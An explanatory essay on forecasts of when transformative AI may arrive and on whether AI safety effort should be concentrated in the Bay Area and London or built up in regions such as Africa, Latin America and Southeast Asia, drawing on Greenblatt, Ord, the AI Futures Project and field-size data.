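# AI timelines and the value of building AI safety capacity outside the main hubs

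## Where AI safety work is done and when transformative AI may arrive

AI safety is the work of preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or because the systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. It consists of technical research on how AI models behave and policy work, such as drafting rules, advising ministries and testing new models for governments. Most people in the field work in or near the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford or Washington, and organisers disagree about how much money and staff to spend on building the field elsewhere. They disagree partly because a new institution in Nairobi or Jakarta may need years before anyone can rely on it, and some forecasters expect AI to transform the world sooner than that.

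Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. A person's "timelines" are the probabilities they assign to it arriving by various dates, and "short" timelines put its arrival within about five years. The organisers might build regional capacity, meaning people, organisations and public bodies outside the main cities that can do safety research, advise governments or respond when AI causes harm.

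### The hubs

In this debate, a hub is a city where AI safety staff, money and contacts with the AI laboratories are concentrated. (Many groups also use the word for a single shared office, as the Singapore AI Safety Hub does.) The Bay Area has OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as independent research groups and shared offices such as Constellation and FAR.Labs, both in Berkeley. London has Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace for research organisations, training programmes and independent researchers. Oxford is mainly an academic centre. Washington has the federal government and the think tanks that try to influence it. A newcomer to any of these cities can find a job, a mentor and a funder locally. Boston, New York, Toronto, Singapore and Cambridge offer some of this on a smaller scale.

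*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field has about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 do technical research and 500 do other work. The author listed every organisation he could find and estimated the staff of each from its website, so the count misses anyone who does safety research in a university department or company that does not advertise it. Readers from the listed organisations suggested corrections both up and down. One at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at 18 rather than the 10 listed. Another, at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which was listed at 25 staff, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with transformative AI.

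Nobody appears to have published a count of these people by city, but the list of organisations provides a rough substitute. Nine of the ten largest technical employers have their main offices in the Bay Area or London, and they employ 257 of the 604 technical staff. The policy side is less concentrated in those two places, and its largest entry is the European AI Office in Brussels, with 50 staff. Neither half of the list includes an organisation based in Africa or Latin America. This may partly reflect where the author looked, and one reader pointed out that he had missed many Chinese research groups.

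Hiring data show a similar pattern for government jobs. Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Of these, 386 were at public institutions, mostly in the United States and Britain, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute alone posted 215. The board reflects the network of the people who run it, and a ministry in Brasília is unlikely to advertise there, so the data probably somewhat exaggerate the concentration of jobs in the United States and Britain.

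Published research is spread more widely than jobs, though the United States has a large share of it. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project, covers about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. American authors appear on 40 percent of them, European authors on 19 percent and Chinese authors on 12 percent. Among the most cited tenth, the American share rises to 58 percent. These figures are old for this field, leave out papers published only in Chinese, and use a broad definition of safety that includes algorithmic fairness and gender bias. They cover a larger and more loosely defined group than the 1,100 people above.

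The best source on local groups is *In-person AI safety communities*, a public directory that volunteers maintain for the website AISafety.com. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* announced the map version and gave a worldwide total of more than 100 groups. In the spring of 2026, the directory had more than 40 entries in the United States, ten in the Netherlands and nine in all of Latin America (in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Ecuador). It had no entries in South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips need.

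A count of seven AI safety communities in Africa, taken from this map, circulated in 2026. The directory itself lists five: AI Safety South Africa, AI Safety East Africa, and three Nigerian student groups without websites, in Nsukka, Lagos and Zaria. Only the South African entry mentions a shared workspace, in Cape Town. The difference matters little because small groups often open and close; versions of the directory from that spring differ on whether groups in Rotterdam and Cambridge are still active. By either count, the Netherlands, with about 18 million people, has more AI safety communities than Africa, with about 1.5 billion.

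A bigger problem with counting entries is that a fortnightly reading club counts the same as a staffed office in London. The directory also covers communities and leaves out most institutions. It omits, for example, the African hub for AI safety research and training that the Global Center on AI Governance runs. So the map is good evidence of where people who already identify with the field can meet, but not of which governments could handle an AI emergency.

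### When transformative AI may arrive

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the small research group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The group's dates are towards the early end of the published range. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group does not forecast transformative AI directly. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for the Automated Coder (the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived) from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update, published in the summer of 2026, moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

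The simplest of the group's methods fits in a few lines. Call the speed-up that AI gives to a company's programmers the "uplift": an uplift of 2 means that they get through coding work twice as fast as they would without it. The forecasters assume that the excess over 1, the part that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. The wait until the Automated Coder is then

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)].

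Kokotajlo's central guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from summer 2026, uplift would reach 20 in spring 2028.

The result depends a good deal on the first number, which nobody knows well. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average speed-up of fourfold, but people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2. It thought this was an underestimate, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a floor. Using 1.04 in the formula, with the other inputs unchanged, lengthens the wait to about 44 months, until the spring of 2030,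 which is two years later than the original result.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates from the length of coding task that AI can complete and from the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods give similar dates, and Kokotajlo takes some confidence from that. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have unintentionally leaned towards values that confirmed what they already believed. The group's ongoing comparison of the predictions in *AI 2027* with events is more persuasive. They find that progress is roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

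Kokotajlo's colleagues are more cautious. Eli Lifland pushes the model's dates later to allow for undetected errors and a possible shortage of training data. He has some reason to trust this adjustment, because when the group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, he said 2030, which he now thinks was the better answer. Brendan Halstead thought the model's estimates were overconfident and lowered them to a 60 percent chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The second figure matters as much as the first for anyone planning an institution, because it means that even a forecaster in this group sees a one-in-five chance that the milestone is more than eight years away.

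All of these dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it and no company choosing to wait. The group has forecast on this basis since the summer update. A planner who thinks a slowdown is likely should move every date later, but can't tell from the forecasts how far.

These numbers can't simply be averaged with other people's, because the forecasters are answering different questions. An Automated Coder is a milestone on the way to transformative AI, and forecasters disagree about how much further there is to go after it. The group's next milestone is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Halstead's adjustments allow for a gap between the two of anywhere from a few months to many years. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has a question on the first "general" AI whose conditions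 include assembling a model car from the instructions. A system could replace every programmer at Anthropic and still fail that condition because it lacked the physical dexterity. The forecasts also differ in whose views they represent. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, and the panel's median doesn't show how far its members disagree, whereas Kokotajlo's median is one person's opinion. Two published dates twenty years apart may therefore reflect a real disagreement about the pace of progress, different definitions, or an assumption about governments that only one of the forecasters has made.

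### Three kinds of regional capacity

"Building capacity" in a region can mean quite different projects, which take different amounts of time.

The most modest form of local capacity is a community with a workspace. Organisers rent a room, run an introductory course and hold a monthly talk, and people who thought nobody else in their city worried about AI meet others who do. Belgrade has a low-cost shared office of this sort, Toronto has one downtown, and Singapore's also hosts hackathons. A community gives people a way into the field, particularly those who cannot move to California because of a mortgage or visa restrictions. It does not produce research by itself, and governments will not turn to it for advice in a crisis.

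Safety capacity also includes trained people, both researchers who can test a model or find a flaw in it and advisers who can explain to a regulator what the flaw means. A community helps to find them, but training them takes longer than an introductory course and needs supervisors, whom most places outside the hubs lack. Trained people can also leave. A city can produce several good researchers and have none of them five years later because employers in London hired them. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the aim was to add researchers to the field or to keep them in the region.

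The most demanding project is building an institution that a government trusts, with a mandate, a budget, and officials who already know whom to call. Even with funding, winning civil servants' trust takes far longer than the month it can take to rent an office. The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious model. Several countries in the Global South have begun to set up their own institutes, and *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, compares existing and planned ones to help them. Civil society groups have also started to build capacity. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* combines research with training and tries to get African priorities into international safety frameworks. The center is also a founding partner of a network of similar organisations across the Global South.

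*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, written by a Brazilian newcomer to the field, sorts that region's efforts in much the same way, into research, field-building and government preparedness. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on another. For example, a country may have an active student group while its government has no plan for AI.

### The trade-off

If a group starts building a national AI safety institute in late 2026, and the institute needs ten years before its government can depend on it, it will be ready in 2036. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, the country will go through the first five years after that without the institute ready. The same money spent in London or Berkeley in 2027 might have paid for research that a laboratory could use before 2031. If the institute instead needs five years and transformative AI is ten years away, the institute will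 be ready five years before it arrives.

Because the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain, planners can only compare the odds that different projects will be ready in time. On Halstead's figures, a project that started in late 2026 and took a little over three years would have a 40 percent chance of being ready before the Automated Coder, and one that took a little over eight years would have a 20 percent chance. Both figures are somewhat pessimistic, because transformative AI may come well after the Automated Coder and because Halstead assumes that nobody slows AI development. Still, the odds fall quickly as a project gets longer, which is why someone might favour a workspace in Nairobi but doubt the case for a national institute there.

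People who accept all of this still disagree about where effort should go. Some would concentrate money and people near the leading laboratories now, because there may be only a few years to influence what they build. Others would spread effort across projects that produce results at different times, some a decade away, because nobody knows when transformative AI will come. A third group would build capacity elsewhere, arguing that countries will most need their own once transformative AI is in use.

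## The case for concentrating effort near the laboratories while time is short

A hub has jobs, mentors and funders no matter when transformative AI arrives, but short timelines add another reason to work there. If a few companies will make the most important decisions about AI before 2031, work that finishes later, or never reaches those companies, may have no effect.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the Berkeley safety research organisation Redwood Research, set out the reasoning in a 2026 reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who wants people to plan for a wide range of arrival dates. Greenblatt accepted the range but thought that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should still focus on short timelines. He didn't mention geography, and only some of his reasons favour working in Berkeley over Nairobi.

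### Why short timelines might deserve most of the effort

Greenblatt puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development at about 25 percent within two and a half years of spring 2026 (late 2028) and 50 percent within five (spring 2031). This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, because research also involves choosing which experiments to run and judging what the results mean. The figures are close to his view before he adjusts for what other experts think. He reports them that way so that people don't defer to an opinion that is already partly based on other people's. Adjusting would widen his range and move the median later, but would also raise his probability for the very shortest timelines. He doubts that the adjustment matters much in practice.

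On these numbers, a regional project that takes two and a half years has a three-in-four chance of being ready before AI automates AI research, and one that takes five years has an even chance. A 50 percent chance of short timelines doesn't by itself justify spending most of the effort on them, so Greenblatt also needs the premise that the same work achieves more if AI arrives soon.

Part of his reason is that the field is neglected. If AI research is automated by 2028, the 1,100 or so people now in the field, plus whoever joins them in the next two years, will have done nearly all the safety work. An extra person adds more to a group of that size than to the much larger field that might exist in 2040. This is a good reason to start soon, but not a reason to choose one place over another. Africa has only a handful of AI safety communities, so a planner who cared only about neglect would pick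 Nairobi over Berkeley. The case for Berkeley also requires showing that the neglected work there matters more.

Greenblatt also thinks a near date is easier to aim at because less will have changed by then. Someone preparing for 2028 knows roughly which companies lead, how their models work and who runs the American government, all of which someone preparing for 2036 has to guess. This favours hubs, since a researcher in Berkeley can design a test for the kind of model that a laboratory is about to release and ask people who work there whether the test is practical. Regional capacity depends less on such detailed knowledge. Officials in Jakarta, for example, could use a team that can evaluate AI models whichever company built them.

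Greenblatt next claims that AI is more dangerous if it arrives soon, and that most interventions do more good where the danger is greater. A safety technique that removes a tenth of the risk would cut a 40 percent chance of catastrophe by four percentage points, but a 10 percent chance by only one. He says that this premise depends on his views about how large the risk is and which interventions have the most leverage, and that dependence is crucial to the question of location. If the main danger is that a company loses control of a system in its own data centres, a technique that the company adopts could prevent it, and an office in Accra probably couldn't. But people in the affected country would have plenty to do if the main danger is criminals using AI to attack hospitals and power grids, and a short timeline would make their absence worse.

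He adds that people tend to think more concretely about things that will happen soon, which he expects to reduce some of their biases. That seems plausible, but an organiser in Cape Town with nine months to train ten people has the same advantage.

### Whether work for short timelines carries over

The strongest argument for concentration is that work aimed at short timelines loses less of its value if the planner guesses wrong. Greenblatt expects such work to remain useful if AI takes longer, and thinks that work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well if AI arrives sooner. For example, a method for monitoring AI agents that is ready in 2028 will still be available in 2035, though it may need updating, whereas an institute that opens in 2035 will be too late to help if timelines are short.

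A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the probability of short timelines. Suppose that work aimed at short timelines is worth 1 if they turn out short and keeps a fraction *s* of that value if they turn out long. Work aimed at long timelines is worth 1 if they turn out long and keeps a fraction *l* if they turn out short. The expected values are then

short-timeline work = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

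long-timeline work = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *l*.

At even odds, which is Greenblatt's figure for five years, short-timeline work is better whenever *s* is larger than *l*. With illustrative values of 70 percent for *s* and 20 percent for *l*, the expected values are 0.85 for short-timeline work and 0.6 for long-timeline work. This assumes that both kinds of work achieve the same amount when the planner has guessed right. If a patient ten-year project would achieve twice as much as a hurried one, its expected value doubles to 1.2, and it becomes the better choice despite the poor transfer.

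Greenblatt presents the asymmetry as his impression of how things go in practice and gives no examples. It probably holds for technical research, because a ministry in Kenya can use a published technique wherever its inventor lives. It holds for skills too, if the people who have them are willing to move. It is much weaker for trust between advisers and governments. Ten more years of safety work in London would produce better research, but a Kenyan minister would still have no one they knew to call. Someone who values regional capacity mainly for those relationships should therefore use a low *s*, which weakens the case for concentration.

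One reader also doubted Greenblatt's belief that work aimed at short timelines does little harm if timelines turn out to be long. The reader argued that Anthropic and others had justified building advanced AI by saying that it might come soon and that careful people should be at the frontier, and had then advanced the frontier. This complaint is more about companies than safety researchers, but it matters for any proposal to send more people to work alongside those companies.

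Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the field's work should go towards making the future very good, beyond avoiding disaster, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain about both. Someone who accepted them would have a reason to care about regional capacity even while expecting AI soon, because how good the future is plausibly depends on which countries get a say in how people use AI.

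### Newcomers who may never catch up

Short timelines also raise doubts about training newcomers at all, and new regional communities consist mostly of newcomers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the capacity-building team at the large AI safety funder Coefficient Giving, urged more people to run training programmes, events and student groups. A commenter replied that perhaps half of those who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year would be below "intelligence escape velocity".

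The phrase describes a race between a newcomer and AI systems, both of which get better at research every year. If the systems are close behind and improving faster, they overtake the newcomer before that person has produced much, and stay ahead. The commenter expected AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, and for this reason would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment.

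If that is right, it hurts new communities far more than established ones. A funder in London can support someone who already has three years of research experience. The student group in Zaria, in northern Nigeria, has to begin with an introductory course, and its members might be ready for their first research project in 2028. But the estimate of one half is only a guess, and the race between newcomers and AI systems is somewhat artificial, because newcomers also use those systems. One reply argued that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute, especially when AI models can fill the gaps in a beginner's knowledge.

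In the same reply, the respondent made a more fundamental objection, that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes through their research. Asked where the impact does come from, the respondent said mostly from helping others understand the risks and what might reduce them, and also from building tools that might help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. The respondent thinks most current alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) is useless, but said the objection didn't depend on that opinion.

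The sceptics conceded that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. They still maintained that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to advance, because mentors and collaborators gain nothing from working with them, and that an AI system will soon be able to manage a team of AI agents better than a person who knows little about safety. The other side asked how this would stop newcomers from talking to policymakers or writing about the risks, and the sceptics didn't give much of an answer.

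The concession exempts some kinds of regional capacity from the argument but not others. An adviser in Nairobi is useful because she knows the ministry and its officials know her, and an AI system's research ability doesn't change that very much. The argument still applies in full to a new technical research group in the same city. It applies least to an institution that a government trusts, but such an institution also takes the longest to build, which is a problem for regional organisers when time is short.

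### What a hub does for speed

Another commenter on the Coefficient Giving post asked whether short timelines make direct work the better choice. The answer was that they weaken the case for high-school programmes somewhat, but that many other people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. If so, most capacity-building still makes sense on very short timelines.

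The career stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* suggest that hubs are part of the reason for this speed. Max Nadeau, then a Harvard student, went to the Bay Area planning to stay three days. He stayed six weeks after someone he met at a retreat offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning bootcamp, and that job led to an internship at Redwood. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and says several people he talked to in the Bay Area encouraged him to try. Rachel Weinberg started The Curve, a conference on AI, and doubts she would have felt qualified to do so if she had lived elsewhere.

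The post's author acknowledges choosing these stories, which leave out people who visited Berkeley and got nowhere. Even taken at face value, they don't show that money should go only to hubs. Nadeau learned that an AI safety community existed from people at Harvard. Ryan Kidd was helping to run a student group at the University of Queensland when he became interested in AI risk. A workshop then brought him from Australia to Berkeley, where he met leading researchers and funders, and he now directs MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers. People outside the hubs found both of them, and people in Berkeley then sped up their careers. On short timelines, the obvious policy is to fund local groups that spot promising people and to pay for those people's flights to California, though a region that hoped to keep them would lose out.

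Greenblatt argues for short timelines but also believes that the field does too little capacity-building. He is particularly keen on retreats, because they make the issues feel real to people and lead them to act, and he wants working researchers to spend more time helping. This indirectly favours hubs, because most of the researchers who would help live in or near them.

### A strategy for student groups

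*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025), written after a workshop for student organisers in Berkeley, gives people outside the laboratories detailed advice based on short timelines. It argues that once AI can do 99 percent of the jobs that people now do remotely, human safety researchers will be largely obsolete and building the field will no longer help. It cites Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities from early 2025, which add up to a 50 percent chance that AI reaches this point by the end of 2027.

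The strategy therefore prioritises people who could do something important within two or three years. Organisers should approach graduate students and professors whose research is already relevant, send them papers, and go to professors' office hours if emails go unanswered. Courses should be selective. Students with technical skills who can't contribute to technical safety within three years should consider governance, where newcomers can catch up sooner because there is less existing research to learn. They could begin by responding to a government's request for comments on a proposed AI rule, since policy think tanks spend much of their time on the same work.

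The author favours small gatherings of well-informed people over large events. Organisers who already do important research shouldn't sacrifice it to run the group, since organisers have often had the most impressive careers to come out of these groups. One commenter agreed from experience and regretted much of the time spent founding a club at college. Another questioned the preference for graduate students, arguing that undergraduates often look more promising over two years and that people with little experience have produced some of the field's best work. The author welcomed this point because undergraduates are easier to recruit.

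The strategy selects people by how soon they can be useful, which favours hubs only to the extent that people elsewhere take longer. It doesn't tell students to move to a hub, nor does it rank universities by their distance from a laboratory. The author evidently expected some foreign readers, since he or she mentions that requests for comments probably have other names outside the United States. The group at Nsukka, in south-eastern Nigeria, could follow most of the advice, although it might have trouble finding a professor who works on anything relevant.

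The deadline behind this argument has also moved. Kokotajlo gave a 19 percent chance that AI would take over remote work in 2025. It didn't, and his median even for the Automated Coder is now mid-2028. A group that turned down a three-year project in early 2025 because time was short would now be more than halfway through it had it accepted. One miss doesn't refute a 19 percent forecast, and Kokotajlo still thinks the remaining time is short. But if the deadline keeps receding, anyone who rejects every project that runs past it will have rejected several that would have finished.

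### Moving to San Francisco

The most influential career advice in the field has the effect of sending people to the hubs because time is short, though it names no city and few writers tell people outright to move. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) asked whether people working on any cause should aim for results sooner, given the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the charity still didn't think everyone should work on AI. Its *Why AGI could be here soon* describes the chance of an explosion in technology before 2030 as high enough to act on. The charity advises people with some work experience to typically spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then apply for jobs. Many of those jobs are in the Bay Area and London, so many readers who take the advice will end up there.

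Organisers in San Francisco link urgency to place more directly. Effective Altruism SF's 2026 newsletter *Welcome to May* says the movement is missing a "narrow period" for influencing the city's people and culture. Manifund, a charity-funding website, ran an essay prize that spring asking why San Francisco's safety scene was so weak when the race to build AI was going on there. Its announcement mentioned short timelines and the unprecedented sums soon to be available from share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI and from OpenAI's new foundation. Many of the new donors presumably live nearby, which is another reason to be in the city while they decide what to fund.

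These organisers consider even Berkeley, a short train ride across the bay, a little too far away. Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, noted in its plans for 2026 that many laboratories were not within walking distance, and that METR was thinking of taking offices in the financial district to be very close to them. Mox wanted to bring laboratory staff and safety people together, partly by giving laboratory employees somewhere to go on nights and weekends, but it admitted that this original hope wasn't going well. This small piece of evidence suggests that being in the right city doesn't guarantee contact with the right people. None of these organisers offers evidence that a laboratory has changed its behaviour because a safety group rented an office nearby.

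Cormac Slade Byrd makes the clearest personal case in *An opening statement on moving to SF* (2026). After two months of studying AI safety in New York, he concluded that he could learn a great deal online, but that "AI is happening in the Bay" and he would have to meet the people building it to understand them and their incentives. He planned to live in San Francisco and then Berkeley, partly to avoid absorbing any single group's assumptions, and to choose a specialism by the end of June. A three-month visit is a modest commitment and easy to reverse, though it is much harder to arrange for someone in Lagos who needs a visa than for an American with a sublet.

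Byrd also worries about how being close to the laboratories affects people. He points out that nearly every major laboratory began because its founders thought the existing ones were too careless. He tentatively suspects that organisations that test models do more harm than good, since they hire from the laboratories, receive computing credits from them and gain prestige by working with them. Working farther away offers some protection from these pressures, but it also means knowing less about what the companies are doing.

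A critic commenting on the Coefficient Giving post applied this complaint to the past, arguing that if earlier efforts to build the safety community led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, those efforts have probably done more harm than good. Defenders answered that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with the world's awareness of the danger. Someone from MATS replied that for every graduate of the programme who works on making AI more capable, eight work on safety. The figure is reassuring about MATS, but it doesn't settle whether safety jobs inside a laboratory slow the race to build more capable AI or help the laboratory compete in it.

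### Betting on one scenario

The most serious objection to concentration is that its value depends on transformative AI arriving soon. If it doesn't arrive until 2040, the people who spent the late 2020s in Berkeley will have left most of the world's governments without advisers, even though there was time to train some.

Greenblatt would answer that the bet is less risky than it looks, because he puts the probability of a five-year timeline as high as 50 percent and because short-timeline work keeps most of its value if he is wrong. This is a good argument for technical research but a poor one for regional institutions, which may have no substitute. He also says "most people", which leaves room for a minority to prepare for later dates. The student-group strategy hedges more practically by advising organisers to write down how the group works and train successors, because timelines may be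 longer than they think and keeping a group alive is much easier than reviving a dead one.

In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set out three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He explained that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior government official, for example, are in different positions. The same reasoning applies to where people work. A civil servant in Jakarta who could advise her own minister next year would probably waste her main advantage by moving to Berkeley to become a junior researcher, even if AGI arrives by 2029.

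## The case for spreading effort because arrival dates are uncertain

If a graduate and a senior official can sensibly plan for different dates, so can different parts of the AI safety field. This is roughly Toby Ord's position. He thinks nobody can know whether transformative AI will arrive in 2028 or 2048, and that the field should collectively prepare for both. Ord doesn't discuss regional communities, but he defends founding organisations, building movements and training students, and anyone building capacity outside the hubs would have to start with such work.

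### What to do early and what to leave until later

Ord set out the underlying theory in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay on how the value of an hour's work depends on the year in which someone does it. (Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.)

Ord's main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness". People can't see a distant danger clearly, so a researcher who starts early may pick the wrong danger, or solve a problem mainstream AI researchers would have solved anyway. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that regulating AI research mattered more. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

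Other considerations also favour an early start. Course setting means working out whether a movement is heading in the right direction, and an early correction improves everything that comes after it. Self-improvement is anything that makes a person or organisation more effective for years with little upkeep, such as education, better management or political influence. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

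The last consideration, "serial depth", applies to work that people have to do in stages. A construction company can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders it hires. Ord was least certain about this consideration, because the business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most.

The nearsightedness problem mostly doesn't apply to money, advocates and political influence, since whoever has them can decide later how to use them. This general-purpose capacity is worth more when people build it early, because it has longer to grow and they lose little if the danger turns out to be different from the one they expected. Ord suggested that career advice might change over the decades, from movement-building and course setting to gathering flexible resources, and finally to specialist technical work. He made an exception for early research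 that would show whether a risk was credible or win the subject academic respect.

A small team in Nairobi that understands AI models and knows the relevant officials would count as general-purpose capacity in this sense. It could work on the problem of cyberattacks or of job losses, whichever came first.

### What survives a shorter horizon

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median respondent gave roughly human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median was 2050. Even if those dates were still the best available, twelve years have passed since he wrote. Ord also recommended concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade", which ended in 2024, so by the essay's timetable the field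 should now be moving from capacity-building towards direct work.

Efforts that rely on growth lose the most value when the horizon is shorter. If, for illustration, an hour of movement-building grows by 20 percent a year, it becomes a hundred hours after about 25 years, but only nine after 12 years and two and a half after five. The AI safety field grew by about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, a rate that would turn one hour into five in five years.

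Ord expected such growth to slow once a movement had reached the people most naturally interested in it. This is perhaps the best reason to apply his argument to new regions. Organisers in Berkeley have presumably found many of those people already, but hardly anyone has looked for them in Jakarta, and nobody knows whether people there would join at the same rate.

Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014, because researchers can now experiment on systems that resemble the ones they worry about. Self-improvement is still useful, but there are fewer years to benefit from it. A student who qualifies in 2029 has two years to use the training if transformative AI arrives in 2031. The case for course setting is weakened least, since working out a better plan may take only weeks.

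Serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, may matter more than Ord thought, at least for institutions. A funder can't win a ministry's trust three times as fast by hiring three times as many advisers. This favors starting soon if there is just enough time to build that trust, and not starting at all if there isn't. A short horizon also makes flexible resources less valuable, because money or influence still unused when transformative AI arrives may no longer be useful.

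### Ord's forecast

In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI. He uses a demanding definition, counting only AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80 percent interval runs from three years to a hundred, with a 10 percent chance that it arrives sooner and a 10 percent chance that it arrives later.

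Ord gives two arguments for a range this wide. First, experts from several fields have disagreed for years, and a forecaster who gives a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Second, many of the forecasters have wide ranges, even those known for a single year. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27 percent chance of it happening by then. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms and got 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for all later ones. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

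Kokotajlo has since narrowed his range. Ord described it as nine months to 14 years in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview published in August 2026. The interviewer questioned how much the late end of such forecasts means, since the AI Futures Project has spent far more time modelling rapid progress than slow progress. The criticism is fair, but it matters less to someone considering a five-year project, who mostly needs to know the chance of arrival before about 2031. Whether the range ends in 2040 or 2100 hardly affects that chance.

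Ord worries that a minister who hears "we don't know" will assume whichever date is most convenient. He compares planning under this uncertainty to running a town near a volcano when some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten. The mayor needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes within a year, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it takes ten. Waiting for the experts to agree won't help, because they probably won't until the eruption begins. A country with no AI safety staff might likewise brief a few officials this year while starting to build an institute, which will take much longer.

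### Hedging or betting

Ord recommends hedging towards early arrival, by which he means putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. But uncertainty about dates isn't enough to justify spreading effort. If the thousandth person in Berkeley would do as much good as the first, a planner should put everyone into the option with the highest expected value. Spreading effort makes sense if each extra person adds less than the one before, or if different people are good at different things.

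A simple model shows how large a hedge might be. Suppose that each doubling of the effort aimed at a period adds the same amount of value, and that work aimed at one period is useless in the other. Let *p* be the chance of early arrival and *k* the number of times more good that effort does if AI arrives early. The best share of effort for short timelines is then

share = *pk* ÷ (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

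Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20 percent. If effort does equal good whether AI arrives early or late, a fifth of it should go to short timelines. If it does three times as much good when AI arrives early, the share rises to 43 percent. To justify a 90 percent share, it would have to do 36 times as much good, or nine times as much at even odds of early arrival, which is closer to Greenblatt's view. The model leaves out work that is useful in both cases, so the exact figures don't mean much, but putting a large majority of effort into short timelines makes sense only if the odds of early arrival are high or effort does far more good in that case.

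Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society should hedge more against AI arriving early. He suspects that the AI safety community is already hedging strongly and may even be actively betting that AI will come soon. He isn't sure, since he can't see everything the community is working on. His evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. This evidence is weak, because people also plead for work they think others are neglecting.

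In the interview, Ord complained about people who say that everyone should do only work that produces results within a year. The interviewer hadn't heard anyone go that far. Ord conceded that these people might be exaggerating to nudge a field they think plans too slowly, and said governments make the bigger mistake by giving too little attention to the possibility that AI arrives early.

### Projects that take five years

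Ord's main example of a slow project is a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, from the first idea to the point where enough people have read it. On his forecast, there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives in the meantime. If the book would be worth *V* when it is in time and nothing when it is late, its expected value is

0.8 × *V* + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8*V*.

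Toby Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. After it came out, he ruled out writing another for the same reason. He now thinks he gave that reason too much weight. Such a book keeps 80 percent of the value it would have if AI timelines were left out of the calculation.

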